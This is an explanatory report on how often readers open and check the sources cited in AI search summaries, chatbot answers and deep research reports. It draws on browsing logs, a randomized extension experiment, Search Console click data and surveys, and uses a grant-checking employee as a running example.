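# Whether readers check the sources behind AI-generated summaries and reports

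## What checking a source involves and how it is measured

AI systems that answer questions from the web usually link to the pages they drew on, so that readers can compare the text with its sources. For example, an employee of a housing association might ask such a system which heat pumps qualify for a public grant and, twenty minutes later, receive a twelve-page report with sixty links. Her manager wants the report that afternoon. She can forward it as it stands or check some or all of it first. If one of the grant limits is wrong, her choice may determine whether the manager budgets on the wrong figure.

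Risk guidance often treats AI systems that only find and summarize information as low-risk. Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, the university's classification of AI agents, has a "Low" tier for systems that can only search, retrieve, summarize and cite, and calls for little more than a checklist and some familiarity with good practice. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lets read-only operations run without approval and reserves human review for operations that change data, move money or contact outsiders. This makes sense for the system's own actions, since it cannot do things like send a payment to the wrong person. But people act on what they read, so an error in the text can still do harm. Treating these systems as low-risk therefore assumes that readers will catch errors, and whether they do is an empirical question. The software vendor Rework states the assumption in *The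 Risk Gradient Across AI Patterns*: "If the AI is wrong, the human catches it before anything is committed."

### The texts and the test

An AI summary is text that an AI system writes from several sources in answer to a query, usually with links to those sources. The best-known kind is the AI Overview, which Google shows on its ordinary search results page. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a custom version of Google's Gemini model works with Google's ranking systems to produce the overview, combining material from supporting web pages. AI Mode is Google's conversational search, in which an AI answer replaces the list of results. Both may use what Google's *AI features and your website* calls "query fan-out", in which the system runs several related searches on parts of the question and writes from the results. The links can therefore lead to pages that an ordinary search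 on the same words would not have found.

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also give cited answers, which a language model writes from web search results. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) points out that only some ChatGPT sessions involve a web search. An answer written without one may have no source to open. A deep research report is a longer cited report, written by an AI agent that has searched the web and read many pages on its own.

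Source checking means comparing a claim in any of these texts with the source cited for it. It tests citation support, which is whether the source states what the AI text attributes to it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, separate this from two easier tests: whether the link works, and whether the linked page is on the right topic. For example, the heat pump report might cite a page for a grant limit, and the link might open a page about heat pumps on the grant agency's website that gives no limit. Onweller and colleagues fail claims that are missing from the cited source as well as claims the source contradicts, and audits like theirs find many of both.

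A cited source can support a claim that is false. If a report correctly copies a figure from an agency's page that is two years out of date, the figure may be wrong, but a reader who compares the report with the page will find that they agree.

### Four steps and a formula

To catch an error by checking sources, a reader must select the claim, open its source, notice that the two do not match, and then correct or discard the claim. The error remains if the reader misses any of these four steps.

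Selecting what to check is hard in a report with sixty links, partly because the reader has to work out what each link covers. To pair claims with links, Onweller and colleagues wrote software that treats a link at the end of a passage as also covering the uncited sentences before it. A reader has to make a similar guess. Opening the source takes a click and sometimes a subscription. Noticing a discrepancy requires finding the right passage, perhaps in a long PDF, and reading it closely enough to see that "up to £7,500" has become "£7,500". A reader who notices may still leave the sentence alone because the deadline is close or because she is unsure which figure is right.

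The catch rate is the share of errors in an AI text that the reader finds and acts on before using the text or passing it on. For errors caught through sources, it is a product of four factors:

catch rate through sources = s × o × d × a

- s is the share of wrong claims that the reader selects for checking.
- o is the share of those selected claims whose source the reader opens.
- d is the share of wrong claims with an opened source in which the reader detects the mismatch.
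- a is the share of detected mismatches on which the reader acts, by correcting or discarding the claim.

Because each factor is conditional on the one before it, the factors can be multiplied without assuming that the steps are independent.

In an invented example, a set of AI reports contains 100 wrong claims. The reader selects 25 of them to check (s = 0.25), opens the source for 20 of those (o = 0.8), detects the mismatch in 10 (d = 0.5) and fixes 9 (a = 0.9). The catch rate is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, or 9 per cent, and 91 errors remain. She opens most of the sources she means to open and fixes nearly everything she finds, but the catch rate can't exceed the smallest of the four factors, so even flawless work after the selection would have caught only 25 errors. If she selected twice as many wrong claims and checked them just as well, she would catch 18, whereas acting on every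 mismatch she detected would raise the total only to 10.

All four factors refer to wrong claims, which makes them awkward to measure. If a study finds that people open the source for one claim in ten, that rate is an average over right and wrong claims. Readers will open the sources for wrong claims more often than that if those claims tend to look odd, but not if they look like the text around them. Multiplying an opening rate from one study by a detection rate from another, with different people and texts, therefore gives a rough guide at best.

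Readers also catch errors without opening any source. The housing employee may know the grant limit from last year's applications, or she may run a second search and find a different figure. If p is the share of errors she catches through sources, and k is the share of the remaining errors she catches in these other ways, her total catch rate is p + (1 − p) × k. With p at 0.09 and k at 0.2, both invented figures, the total is about 27 per cent. She can also discover in these ways that the agency page is outdated, which a comparison with the cited source would miss.

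### What each instrument records

Researchers observe readers in five main ways, most of which track whether they open sources, because opening a source leaves a record in the browser.

| Instrument | What it records | Steps it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing logs | Addresses and times of the pages people visit | Opening, by inference |
| Website-side click counts | How often a site's links appear, and clicks on them | Opening, for one site at a time |
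| Field experiments | Everyday behaviour with and without an AI summary, assigned at random | Opening, and the summary's effect on it |
| Observed laboratory tasks | Clicks, hovers, reading and writing during a set task | Opening and some signs of selection; detection and action if the researcher knows which claims are wrong |
| Surveys | What people say they do | Any step, as people remember it |

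Browsing logs have the advantage of recording people's ordinary behavior. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center used logs from 900 US adults, whose devices recorded every page they visited in March 2025. The logs contained only addresses and times, so the researchers had to infer the clicks. In April they collected the results page for each search again and noted up to three of the sources cited in its AI Overview. They counted a click on a cited source if the next address in a participant's log after a search matched one of those sources.

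This method has several limitations. A panelist who expanded the list and opened a fourth source does not count as having opened a cited one. If a page appeared both in the overview and among the ordinary results, a visit to it counts as opening a cited source whichever link the panelist used. The overview in April may also have differed from the one in March, since the same query can bring up different citation cards a minute later (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky*, 2025). Because Google chooses which searches get an overview, a difference between searches with and without one may come from the questions people asked. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query and for differences between panelists, but make no causal claim.

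Researchers must infer even more from logs of chat use. Shi and colleagues used records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. They treated repeated loads of one ChatGPT conversation as a single session and started a new session after a gap of more than an hour. They counted a visit to an outside website as a referral only if the browser had passed along the address of the referring page. The data did not include the prompts, so researchers cannot tell whether a person wanted to verify a claim or had asked for a link to a shop.

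Website owners can also see counts of these clicks. Google's Search Console, which shows them how their pages perform in search, has included clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode since December 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (2026) quotes the definitions. An impression is one showing of a link to the site in an AI feature, a click is a visit to the site from that feature, and the click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. These counts cover far more people than any panel. But they combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, as International Business Times' *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports, and Google withholds the individual queries. Sites' own traffic records can also include visits unrelated to AI Overviews. The Wikipedia data behind *Impact of AI Search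 Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) mix Google with other search engines, and Google showed an AI Overview for only some queries.

Click-through rates from a log and from Search Console can't be compared directly because their denominators differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people each see an AI Overview with three links, and six of them click one link. The same six clicks give a click-through rate of 6 per cent per page visit, or 2 per cent (6 out of 300) per link displayed.

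Only a field experiment can show that the AI summary itself changes how often people click. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 US participants install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual, and a third group, which Agarwal and Sen treat as exploratory, went to AI Mode for every search. One outcome they measure is the zero-click search, in which the user opens no outside website from the results page. They count clicks on advertisements separately, so a search that ends on a sponsored link is still zero-click in their data, though other studies may classify it differently.

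The design provides strong evidence about cause but weaker evidence about source checking. Agarwal and Sen's main measure counts clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the page except advertisements, so it does not separate links inside the overview from the ordinary results below. Their extension also records what happens after a click. In an article for ProMarket, they mention time spent on the site and bounce rates (how often visitors leave immediately). These come closer to measuring whether people read a source, but not whether they notice an error.

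Researchers can observe more of the process in a laboratory. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to study answers from nine chat systems and judge their accuracy. They recorded clicks on references as a sign of active verification and cursor hovers as a sign of attention. They acknowledge that cursor data may miss some of what people look at. The bigger problem is probably that the students were told to judge accuracy, whereas the housing employee is not. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) followed people as they wrote an essay with an AI assistant, and separately logged when they interacted with citations, read, added a citation, wrote and prompted the AI. Records like these can show whether a person who opened a source went on to read it. To measure d and a, though, the researcher must also know which claims are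 wrong, for instance by planting errors in the text, and an outside observer of everyday browsing almost never knows this.

Researchers can use surveys to learn what a reader's behavior doesn't show, such as why she doubted one sentence and not the next, or whether she already knew the answer. But people misremember, and checking sources is a habit they like to claim. Agarwal and Sen tried to limit flattering answers in their closing survey by paying participants beforehand and telling them that their replies would not affect the payment. This removes one motive for such answers but doesn't help participants remember accurately. The wording matters too, since a person who says she "checks the sources" may compare claims with the cited pages or only glance at the websites' names.

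### Why a click is an imperfect measure

People often click a link to read more, buy something or use a service rather than to check a claim. Search consultant Lily Ray, cited by International Business Times, found that clicks from Google's AI features were concentrated on login pages, free tools and giveaways. People rarely visit such pages to verify what a summary says.

Counting visits to sources can also miss some checks. Some interfaces show a passage from the source when the reader points at a citation. The design in *Attribution Gradients* (2025) shows excerpts next to the answer, sorted by whether they support or contradict the claim. A reader can compare the claim with this evidence without visiting the source's website, so neither a browsing log nor the website's own count would record the check. Because readers rarely click on cited sources, missing even a modest number of these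 checks could make the estimated rate of checking much too low.

What readers do after a click can also be a misleading measure of checking. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* defines a quality click as one after which the user does not quickly click back. This is a sensible measure for a publisher who wants readers to stay, but it can miss quick checks. If the housing employee opens the agency's page, finds the grant limit in the first paragraph, sees that the report has it right and returns to her text within ten seconds, her visit would not count as a quality click, even though she checked the source.

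## How often people open the sources behind AI search summaries

In ordinary searching, people rarely open a source cited in an AI Overview. The most direct estimate is that they do so in one page view in a hundred. Other evidence suggests a few in a hundred, and a small usability study found a higher rate. Unless the interface shows excerpts, readers have to open a source to compare a claim with it, so these rates limit how much source checking can take place. The same research also found that people visit fewer websites of any kind when Google shows an overview.

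### Browsing logs from March 2025

US adults in a Pew Research Center browsing study clicked a link inside Google's AI Overview on 1 per cent of visits to search pages that had one (*Google users are less likely to click on links*, 2025). They clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without an overview. The study covered 68,879 distinct Google searches that 900 adults made in March 2025. The researchers repeated those searches in April, and 12,593 of them (18 per cent) brought up an AI Overview.

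This comes to very few clicks. About 520 of the panelists made at least one search that month that produced an overview, and 1 per cent of 12,593 is 126. On that rough count, at most one in four of them opened a cited source in the whole of March, and fewer if some people clicked repeatedly. (The count is rough because Pew rounded the percentage and a search can involve more than one page visit.)

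People ended their browsing session on 26 per cent of visits to pages with an AI overview, compared with 16 per cent of visits to pages without one. Pew counted a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds or more, so these figures include people who switched to their email to type in what they had just read.

Pew's 1 per cent figure could be too low or too high. Pew missed clicks on links beyond the three it recorded (88 per cent of overviews cited three or more sources) and on sources that had dropped out of the overview by April. It also counted some clicks on ordinary results as clicks on overview sources. The missed clicks are probably the bigger problem, since Google changes the links so often. But even if Pew missed two clicks for each one it counted, the rate would be only 3 per cent.

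Google rejected the study, saying it relied on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports. The objection has some force against the comparison between 8 and 15 per cent, because Google does not show overviews at random. They appeared for only 8 per cent of searches of one or two words, compared with 53 per cent of searches of ten words or more and 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word. Someone who types the name of her bank wants its website, whereas someone who asks how long a heat pump lasts may be satisfied with a number on the results page. People might therefore have clicked less on longer searches and questions even without an overview.

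The rate for links inside the overview doesn't depend on that comparison. An unrepresentative panel could still distort that rate, but only a very unusual one would hide a widespread habit of opening sources.

### What happened when an experiment removed the overviews

Agarwal and Sen's field experiment avoids the problem of different questions because it hid overviews for a randomly chosen group. They recruited participants in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and finished collecting data on 10 February. Participants had to use Chrome on a desktop computer and to have visited Google at least ten times and at least 25 different websites in the previous 20 days. These minimums kept out people who mainly use their computers for paid surveys. Of the 1,065 participants, 396 saw Google as usual, 374 had their overviews hidden and 295 went to AI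 Mode.

The extension also identified searches that would have brought up an overview if it had not removed it. This let Agarwal and Sen compare the same kind of search in both groups. Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, on about 42 per cent of searches. These are the results from their April 2026 draft:

| Type of search | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | Outside clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
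| Google produced an overview | Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no overview | Outside clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Google produced no overview | Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

On the affected searches, the overview reduced outside clicks by 38 per cent and raised the share of zero-click searches by a third. The searches without an overview serve as a placebo test, because the extension had nothing to remove from those pages. The small differences between the two groups on these searches are within the range of chance. If the extension itself had changed people's habits, or if one group had happened to include people who click more, a gap should have appeared there too.

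Over two weeks, people without overviews made about 7.6 more outside clicks on the affected searches than the control group, which averaged 16. The control group did not make up the difference elsewhere. Both groups made about the same number of searches, and Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful change in clicks on advertisements or other parts of Google, though they measured these less precisely.

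Almost all of the drop in outside clicks came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google placed more than 80 per cent of them. With the overview in that position, people made 0.32 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.60 when it was hidden. When the overview sat lower down, the figures were 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, getting 0.12 per search below a top-placed overview and 0.23 when the extension hid the overview. The experiment did not vary the overview's position, so it does not show whether moving overviews down would restore the clicks. Google may put overviews lower on searches where people were going to click anyway.

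### Why fewer clicks do not mean less checking

These results count visits to websites from any link on the results page except advertisements, so they don't show how often people checked an overview. Someone who opens an ordinary result below an overview may be checking what they just read, or may have skipped the overview. The group without overviews had no AI text to check, so its additional clicks came from people looking for an answer. The fall from 0.61 to 0.38 therefore doesn't mean that source checking fell by 38 per cent.

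Still, it affects how errors get through. Suppose the housing employee searches for the heat pump grant limit. Without an overview, she would probably open the grant agency's page and read the limit there, along with any conditions. With an overview, she may read only a paraphrase, and if it leaves out a condition, she needs a separate check to find it.

Agarwal and Sen report in a ProMarket article that links inside AI Overviews produced about 8 per cent of all clicks. This is the closest figure to a measure of how often people open the sources, but its meaning depends on what "all clicks" covers, which they do not define. The calculation below uses numbers from their revised paper, as PPC Land reports them.

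- If "all clicks" means outside clicks on searches with an overview, which ran at 0.37 per search, people clicked a link in the overview about 3 times per 100 such searches (0.08 × 0.37 ≈ 0.03).
- If it also includes outside clicks on searches without an overview, the average was 0.53 per search, and overviews appeared on 41 per cent of searches. That gives about 10 clicks per 100 searches with an overview (0.08 × 0.53 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.10).

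Both results are higher than Pew's 1 per cent, probably partly because Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks directly, while Pew had to infer them. The gap also appears in searches without an overview. Half of these searches in the experiment's control group led to an outside click, compared with 15 per cent of visits in Pew's study. Agarwal and Sen also studied active desktop users, who may click more than the general population.

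Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information and their comfort with AI tools from 1 to 5. Among those who then saw overviews, people with a trust rating of 4 or 5 made about 0.10 fewer outside clicks per affected search than the rest, and people with a comfort rating of 4 or 5 made 0.14 fewer. They may have relied more on the overviews, but they may also have asked different questions. Hiding overviews had a larger effect on people comfortable with AI and on those over 37, but its effect did not differ reliably by trust, gender or race.

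Participants did not seem to miss the overviews. In the closing survey, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, with no meaningful difference between them. More than 95 per cent had noticed no change to their searches or were unsure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert visitors from websites without measurably improving the experience of searching. People who visited far fewer websites also felt just as well informed. Wrong answers would not necessarily have lowered these ratings, because participants rated how good the information seemed and the survey did not test whether it was correct.

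Participants whom the extension sent to AI Mode clicked even less often. They made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches in the control group, and 70 per cent of their searches ended without an outside click, compared with 60 per cent in the control group. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, so the click rate per question was probably lower. But the comparison can't show how much AI Mode itself reduces clicking, because many people in this group removed the extension or installed another that bypassed AI Mode, and those who stayed may have been unusually happy with AI answers. Even so, those who stayed rated the information about a point lower than the control group did.

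### The June revision and "bounce clicks"

Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June 2026, but their main results changed little. When an overview appeared, users made 39.8 per cent fewer outside clicks and 34.5 per cent more zero-click searches. The revised sample excludes some participants for data quality reasons, including 19 paid raters of Google's search results.

The revision adds a test in which Agarwal and Sen swapped the assignments after the first two weeks. According to Search Engine Journal, participants who began to see overviews clicked less than before, and those who stopped seeing them clicked more. Because the same people changed their behavior when the page changed, a hidden difference between the groups is even less likely to explain the original result.

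Agarwal and Sen also sorted the searches by purpose. Searches for information made up 71 per cent of the total, and for these, hiding the overview added 0.26 outside clicks per affected search. They found no reliable effect on searches for a particular website or for something to buy, although they had fewer of these. Google also shows overviews most often on informational searches (53 per cent of them). So the lost visits are mainly from people looking for facts, whom an error in the overview could mislead.

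Liz Reid, who heads Google Search, attributes the missing visits to overviews reducing "bounce clicks", in which a person opens a page and leaves it almost at once. If she is right, the lost clicks were mostly worthless to both readers and websites. Search Engine Journal notes that Google has not released data to support the claim. The revised paper allows a test of it, because Agarwal and Sen compared how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often a visit ended within ten seconds without any interaction, and how long people stayed on the site.

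None of the three differed measurably between the groups. About 18 per cent of visits ended within ten seconds whether or not people saw overviews, and about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results.

The steady bounce rate counts against Reid's explanation. With overviews, people made 0.37 outside clicks per affected search, of which 18 per cent, or about 0.07, were bounces. Without overviews they made 0.62, which is 0.25 more. If those additional clicks had all been bounces, there would have been 0.32 bounces among 0.62 clicks, a rate of 51 per cent. The actual rate stayed at about 18 per cent, so the additional clicks must have included bounces at a similar rate. A modest difference could still have gone undetected, and time on a page is a noisy measure.

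"Bounce" is a poor category for studying source checking, since a successful check can take less than ten seconds. Some of the 18 per cent may have been quick checks, but these look the same in a browser record as visits to the wrong page. The comparison also covers outside clicks in general, so it doesn't show whether people who clicked on a source inside the overview read it carefully.

### What website owners can now see

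Until late 2026, site owners could not count clicks from AI search summaries themselves. In July, Google executive Nick Fox wrote that AI features in Search sent billions of clicks to websites every week, while Search as a whole sent billions every day, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*. He gave no exact numbers and did not say how often people saw the links, so we cannot work out what share of clicks came from AI features or how often people clicked the links they saw.

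Google opened its AI search click data to site owners worldwide on 1 December 2026. Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally* reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had given Google until 3 December to do so for UK publishers. The authority's requirement, which Search Engine Roundtable quotes, covers impressions, clicks and click-through rates. It lets Google combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Google has done so for all site owners.

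Google presented the data favorably in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates*, writing that half of the sites whose links appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate from those features than from Search overall. The same day, search consultant Nati Elimelech published a check of ten sites that seemed to show the opposite. Their combined click-through rate over the 30 days to 28 November was 2.7 per cent from AI features and 7.1 per cent from web search, according to Search Engine Journal.

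Both can be true, because Google counted each site once while Elimelech gave more weight to sites with more impressions. Suppose there are two sites. The small one has 1,000 impressions in AI features and 1,000 in search overall, and gets 30 clicks from AI features and 20 from search overall. The large one has 100,000 impressions in each, and gets 2,500 clicks from AI features and 7,000 from search overall. Half of the sites (the small one) have a higher click rate from AI features. But the combined click rate is 2.5 per cent from AI features (2,530 clicks out of 101,000 impressions) and 7 per cent from search overall (7,020 out of 101,000).

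Elimelech's sites suggest how this might happen. Their overall click rates ranged from 0.8 to 25.7 per cent, but none had a rate above about 3.3 per cent from AI features. A site with a very low click rate in ordinary search can therefore have a higher rate in AI features that is still low, while a site with a high rate in ordinary search will almost certainly have a lower one.

There are several reasons not to lean too heavily on the ten-site figures:

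- Search Console's overall rate includes clicks and impressions from AI features. The rate for ordinary results alone must therefore be higher than 7.1 per cent, which makes the real gap wider.
- Google lost some AI impressions to a logging error between 9 and 11 November. If it still counted the clicks, the rate from AI features came out too high.
- Companies run automated queries to see whether AI answers mention their brands. These add impressions with no human reader behind them, so the rate among people may be higher than the reports suggest.

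A single site or query can also dominate an average. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* reports about 250,000 clicks from 165 million impressions, or 0.15 per cent, across a second collection of more than ten sites. One site had 92.8 per cent of those impressions and 68.5 per cent of the clicks. Without it, the combined rate would be about 0.7 per cent. Search Engine Journal found that one article on its own website had 10.35 million impressions in AI features in under three weeks and a click-through rate of 0.07 per cent. Nearly all of the article's impressions in the ordinary search report came from one long query, repeated word for word.

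### Rates per page and rates per link

The site owners' figures must be converted before they can be compared with Pew's. For example, if 1,000 pages each show an overview with five links to five different sites, and people click ten times in total, the rate is 1 per cent per page but 0.2 per cent per displayed link (10 out of 5,000). Search Console's charts come close to the rate per link, except that they count two links to the same site in one AI answer as a single impression, according to the Polish trade article *Google pokazuje w Search Console kliknięcia z odpowiedzi AI w wyszukiwarce* (2026). If two of the five links on every page led to the same site, the sites would together record 4,000 impressions and a rate of 0.25 per cent.

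Most overviews in Pew's study cited at least three sources, so its click rate of 1 per cent per page is roughly 0.3 per cent per link or less. Search Engine Roundtable's 0.15 per cent is similar, but Elimelech's 2.7 per cent is far higher. If every site cited in a five-link overview were clicked as often as his ten sites, people would click a source on roughly one overview in seven, which is more than even the higher reading of Agarwal and Sen's figure. His sites are probably not typical of the pages that Google cites, and his figure includes AI Mode. Still, his result is a good reason not to treat Pew's 1 per cent, which dates from March 2025, as a fixed rate.

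Average click-through rates may be less informative than rates for each type of page. Lily Ray found the highest click-through rates from AI features on pages where people still had to do something on the website, such as log in, download a template or enter a giveaway. The lowest rates, across more than 30 sites, were on pages that an AI can easily summarize, such as definitions, product specifications and "best of" lists. Pages of quotations and greetings got almost no clicks despite millions of impressions. Someone checking a date or a technical figure would often need to open a definition or specification page, so the sites' average rates may overstate how often people open a source to check a fact.

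Google also says that nearly a third of clicks from its AI features take people to a site they had not visited from Search in the past year. Google reasonably presents this as good news for publishers. The figure doesn't measure how many people clicked to check a claim.

### A usability study and a baseline from Wikipedia

*The First-Ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews* (2025), a smaller study, found more frequent clicking. Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk recorded people doing search tasks and found that the rate of clicking on citations was 19 per cent on mobile phones and 7.4 per cent on desktop computers. The recordings showed clicks directly, whereas Pew had to infer them from web addresses. But the participants knew they were being watched and had a task to complete, which probably made them more thorough than they would be at home. With about 70 participants, a few diligent people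 could also have raised the rate considerably. The study is better evidence that people will open sources under some conditions than of how often they normally do.

Readers rarely opened references in human-written text either, so AI may not be the cause of the low rates in ordinary searching. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged clicks on references across the English Wikipedia for a month. Readers clicked a reference on 0.29 per cent of page views. The rate was 0.56 per cent on desktop computers and 0.13 per cent on mobile phones, whereas Indig and van Buskirk found that phone users clicked more. Readers also clicked more often on short articles and on articles of lower quality. Piccardi and colleagues take this to suggest that people turn to the references when an article lacks the information they came for, which is different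 from checking what the article says.

Pew's 1 per cent doesn't look low compared with that baseline. People may open the sources behind an AI Overview somewhat more often than they open Wikipedia's references, but the comparison is loose because a Wikipedia article can have hundreds of references and many visitors read only its first paragraph.

Wikipedia, however, depends less than Google's AI overviews on each reader checking the sources, because volunteer editors compare its articles with their references. When an editor corrects a figure, everyone who reads the article afterwards gets the corrected version, so one careful person can make up for thousands who never open the sources. Google may generate a different overview for the next person who asks, or for the same person a minute later. A reader who finds a wrong grant limit in an overview can report it to Google, but she can't correct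 the text herself.

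## What people say about their own checking

Far more people say they open the sources behind AI answers than browsing logs would suggest. GWI, a consumer research company, reported in 2026 that 50 per cent of people who use AI search features every day say they click through to a cited source, compared with 28 per cent of those who use them once a week or a few times a month and 14 per cent of those who use them less. Search Engine Journal published the figures without the sample size, the dates or the wording of the question, so someone who said yes may have clicked only once or may click every time.

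### Search answers and chatbots

The *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford, includes survey data on how often people click the links in AI answers to their searches. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) between 5 June and 15 July 2025. Of the 54 per cent who had seen such an answer in the previous week, 33 per cent said they always or often click through, 37 per cent said sometimes, and 28 per cent said rarely or never. Nearly 40 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 said always or often, compared with 28 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

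Half of the people who had seen AI search answers said they trusted them. Of these, 46 per cent said they always or often click the source links, compared with 20 per cent of those who distrusted the answers. If people clicked mainly to check, we might expect those who distrust the answers to click more. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click to learn more, or that people who click come to trust the answers because they see that the sources agree. People who distrust the answers may also skip them, and so have nothing to check.

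The Reuters Institute asked a similar question about chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini in 2026. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4 per cent of all respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. But only 9 per cent used chatbots for news at all. Among those who did, 42 per cent said they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette, ranging from 26 per cent in Denmark to 56 per cent in South Korea. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4 per cent next to the 44 per cent of chatbot users who trust AI news, as if both were shares of users, but the 4 per cent is a share of all respondents.

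The institute also asked people why they click. Among those who do, 51 per cent of chatbot users said they want more detail, compared with 59 per cent of search users and 60 per cent of social media users. Chatbot users were more likely than the other two groups to say they want to verify the news or find out more about its source. But more detail was still their most common reason, so treating every click as a check would overstate how much people check, even if they report their clicking accurately.

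The institute's most recent survey covered 18,921 people in nine countries between 14 August and 28 September 2026, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 75 per cent of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. Yet only 21 per cent said they use AI because its information is more reliable than what they get elsewhere, while 64 per cent said they use it because it is faster and easier, and checking sources would take up some of the time they save.

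Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 60 per cent of US adults said they ever read AI summaries, 30 per cent said they don't and 10 per cent were unsure. The sample was 5,119 adults, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In another Pew survey, only one in five people who had seen the summaries found them extremely or very useful, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*.

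Few people say they rely on the AI summary alone. In May 2025, Morning Consult (2025), a US polling company, asked American adults what they do in a typical online search. Ten per cent said they only use the AI summary, 18 per cent said they usually use it but sometimes scroll further, and 31 per cent said they use the summary and the ordinary results equally often. People who scroll down see other websites' titles and excerpts, which may be enough to make them doubt the summary, but they haven't yet opened a source.

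### Workers who skip the check

In a survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, 66 per cent of workers said they rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (Desmarais, 2025, Euronews), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

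In their country summaries, University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) label the item "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy". The label gives no frequency, so a worker who checked 99 outputs and skipped one could truthfully say she had done this. Desmarais writes that most employees "admit they don't fact-check" AI results, which makes not checking sound like a general habit.

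The item also covers more than source checking. A worker can evaluate an answer from her own knowledge, and much of what people produce with AI at work, such as emails or code, cites no sources. The housing employee could forward a report without opening any of its sixty links and still feel she had evaluated it, because the grant limits looked about right.

The share varied widely by country, with 51 per cent in New Zealand and 78 per cent in China, according to the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Chinese workers were also more likely to report presenting AI-generated content as their own (87 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in New Zealand) and making mistakes because of AI (73 per cent, compared with 46 per cent). They may use AI for more of their work or be more willing to admit these things in a survey, so the difference in the first figure may not come from different checking habits.

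### Shares of people and shares of visits

A question such as "do you ever click on the sources?" measures a share of people, while Pew's 1 per cent figure, from browsing logs, is a share of visits to search pages. The two figures can differ widely even if everyone answers accurately.

Suppose that 100 people each see 25 AI Overviews a month. (This is realistic, since Pew Research Center panelists who saw any AI summaries in March 2025 averaged about 24 searches that produced one.) Fifty of them never click a source, and the other 50 each click once every two months, which makes 25 clicks a month. Only 1 per cent of the 2,500 Overviews seen each month get a click, yet half of the people can truthfully say that they sometimes click. A log of a single month would show clicks from at most 25 of those 50 people.

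The same reasoning could explain GWI's finding that daily users are the most likely to click. If everyone has the same 2.3 per cent chance of clicking each time they see an overview, and the question covers the past month, someone who saw 30 overviews has a 50 per cent chance of having clicked at least once (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50). The chance is 9 per cent for someone who saw four and about 2 per cent for someone who saw one. Daily users could therefore reach 50 per cent without being any more careful than other people.

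GWI's less frequent users reported more clicking than this model predicts (28 and 14 per cent). If GWI asked whether people ever click, daily users may be less likely to click on any given visit, unless the occasional users exaggerated more. Search Engine Journal instead concludes that daily users have "a consistent habit" of going on from the overview to the source. The figures alone don't support that, because their meaning depends on how GWI worded the question.

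The Reuters Institute's 2025 result is harder to explain this way, because "often" already describes how regularly a person clicks. The table below shows the institute's survey answers as a share of visits under three interpretations of the wording. It assumes that everyone sees the same number of AI answers and that people who said "rarely" or "never" do not click at all.

| "Always or often" means a click on | "Sometimes" means a click on | Share of visits with a click |
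|---|---|---|
| 1 visit in 3 | 1 visit in 10 | 15% |
| 1 visit in 10 | 1 visit in 50 | 4% |
| 1 visit in 40 | 1 visit in 200 | 1% |

For example, the second row is 0.33 × 1/10 + 0.37 × 1/50 ≈ 0.04.

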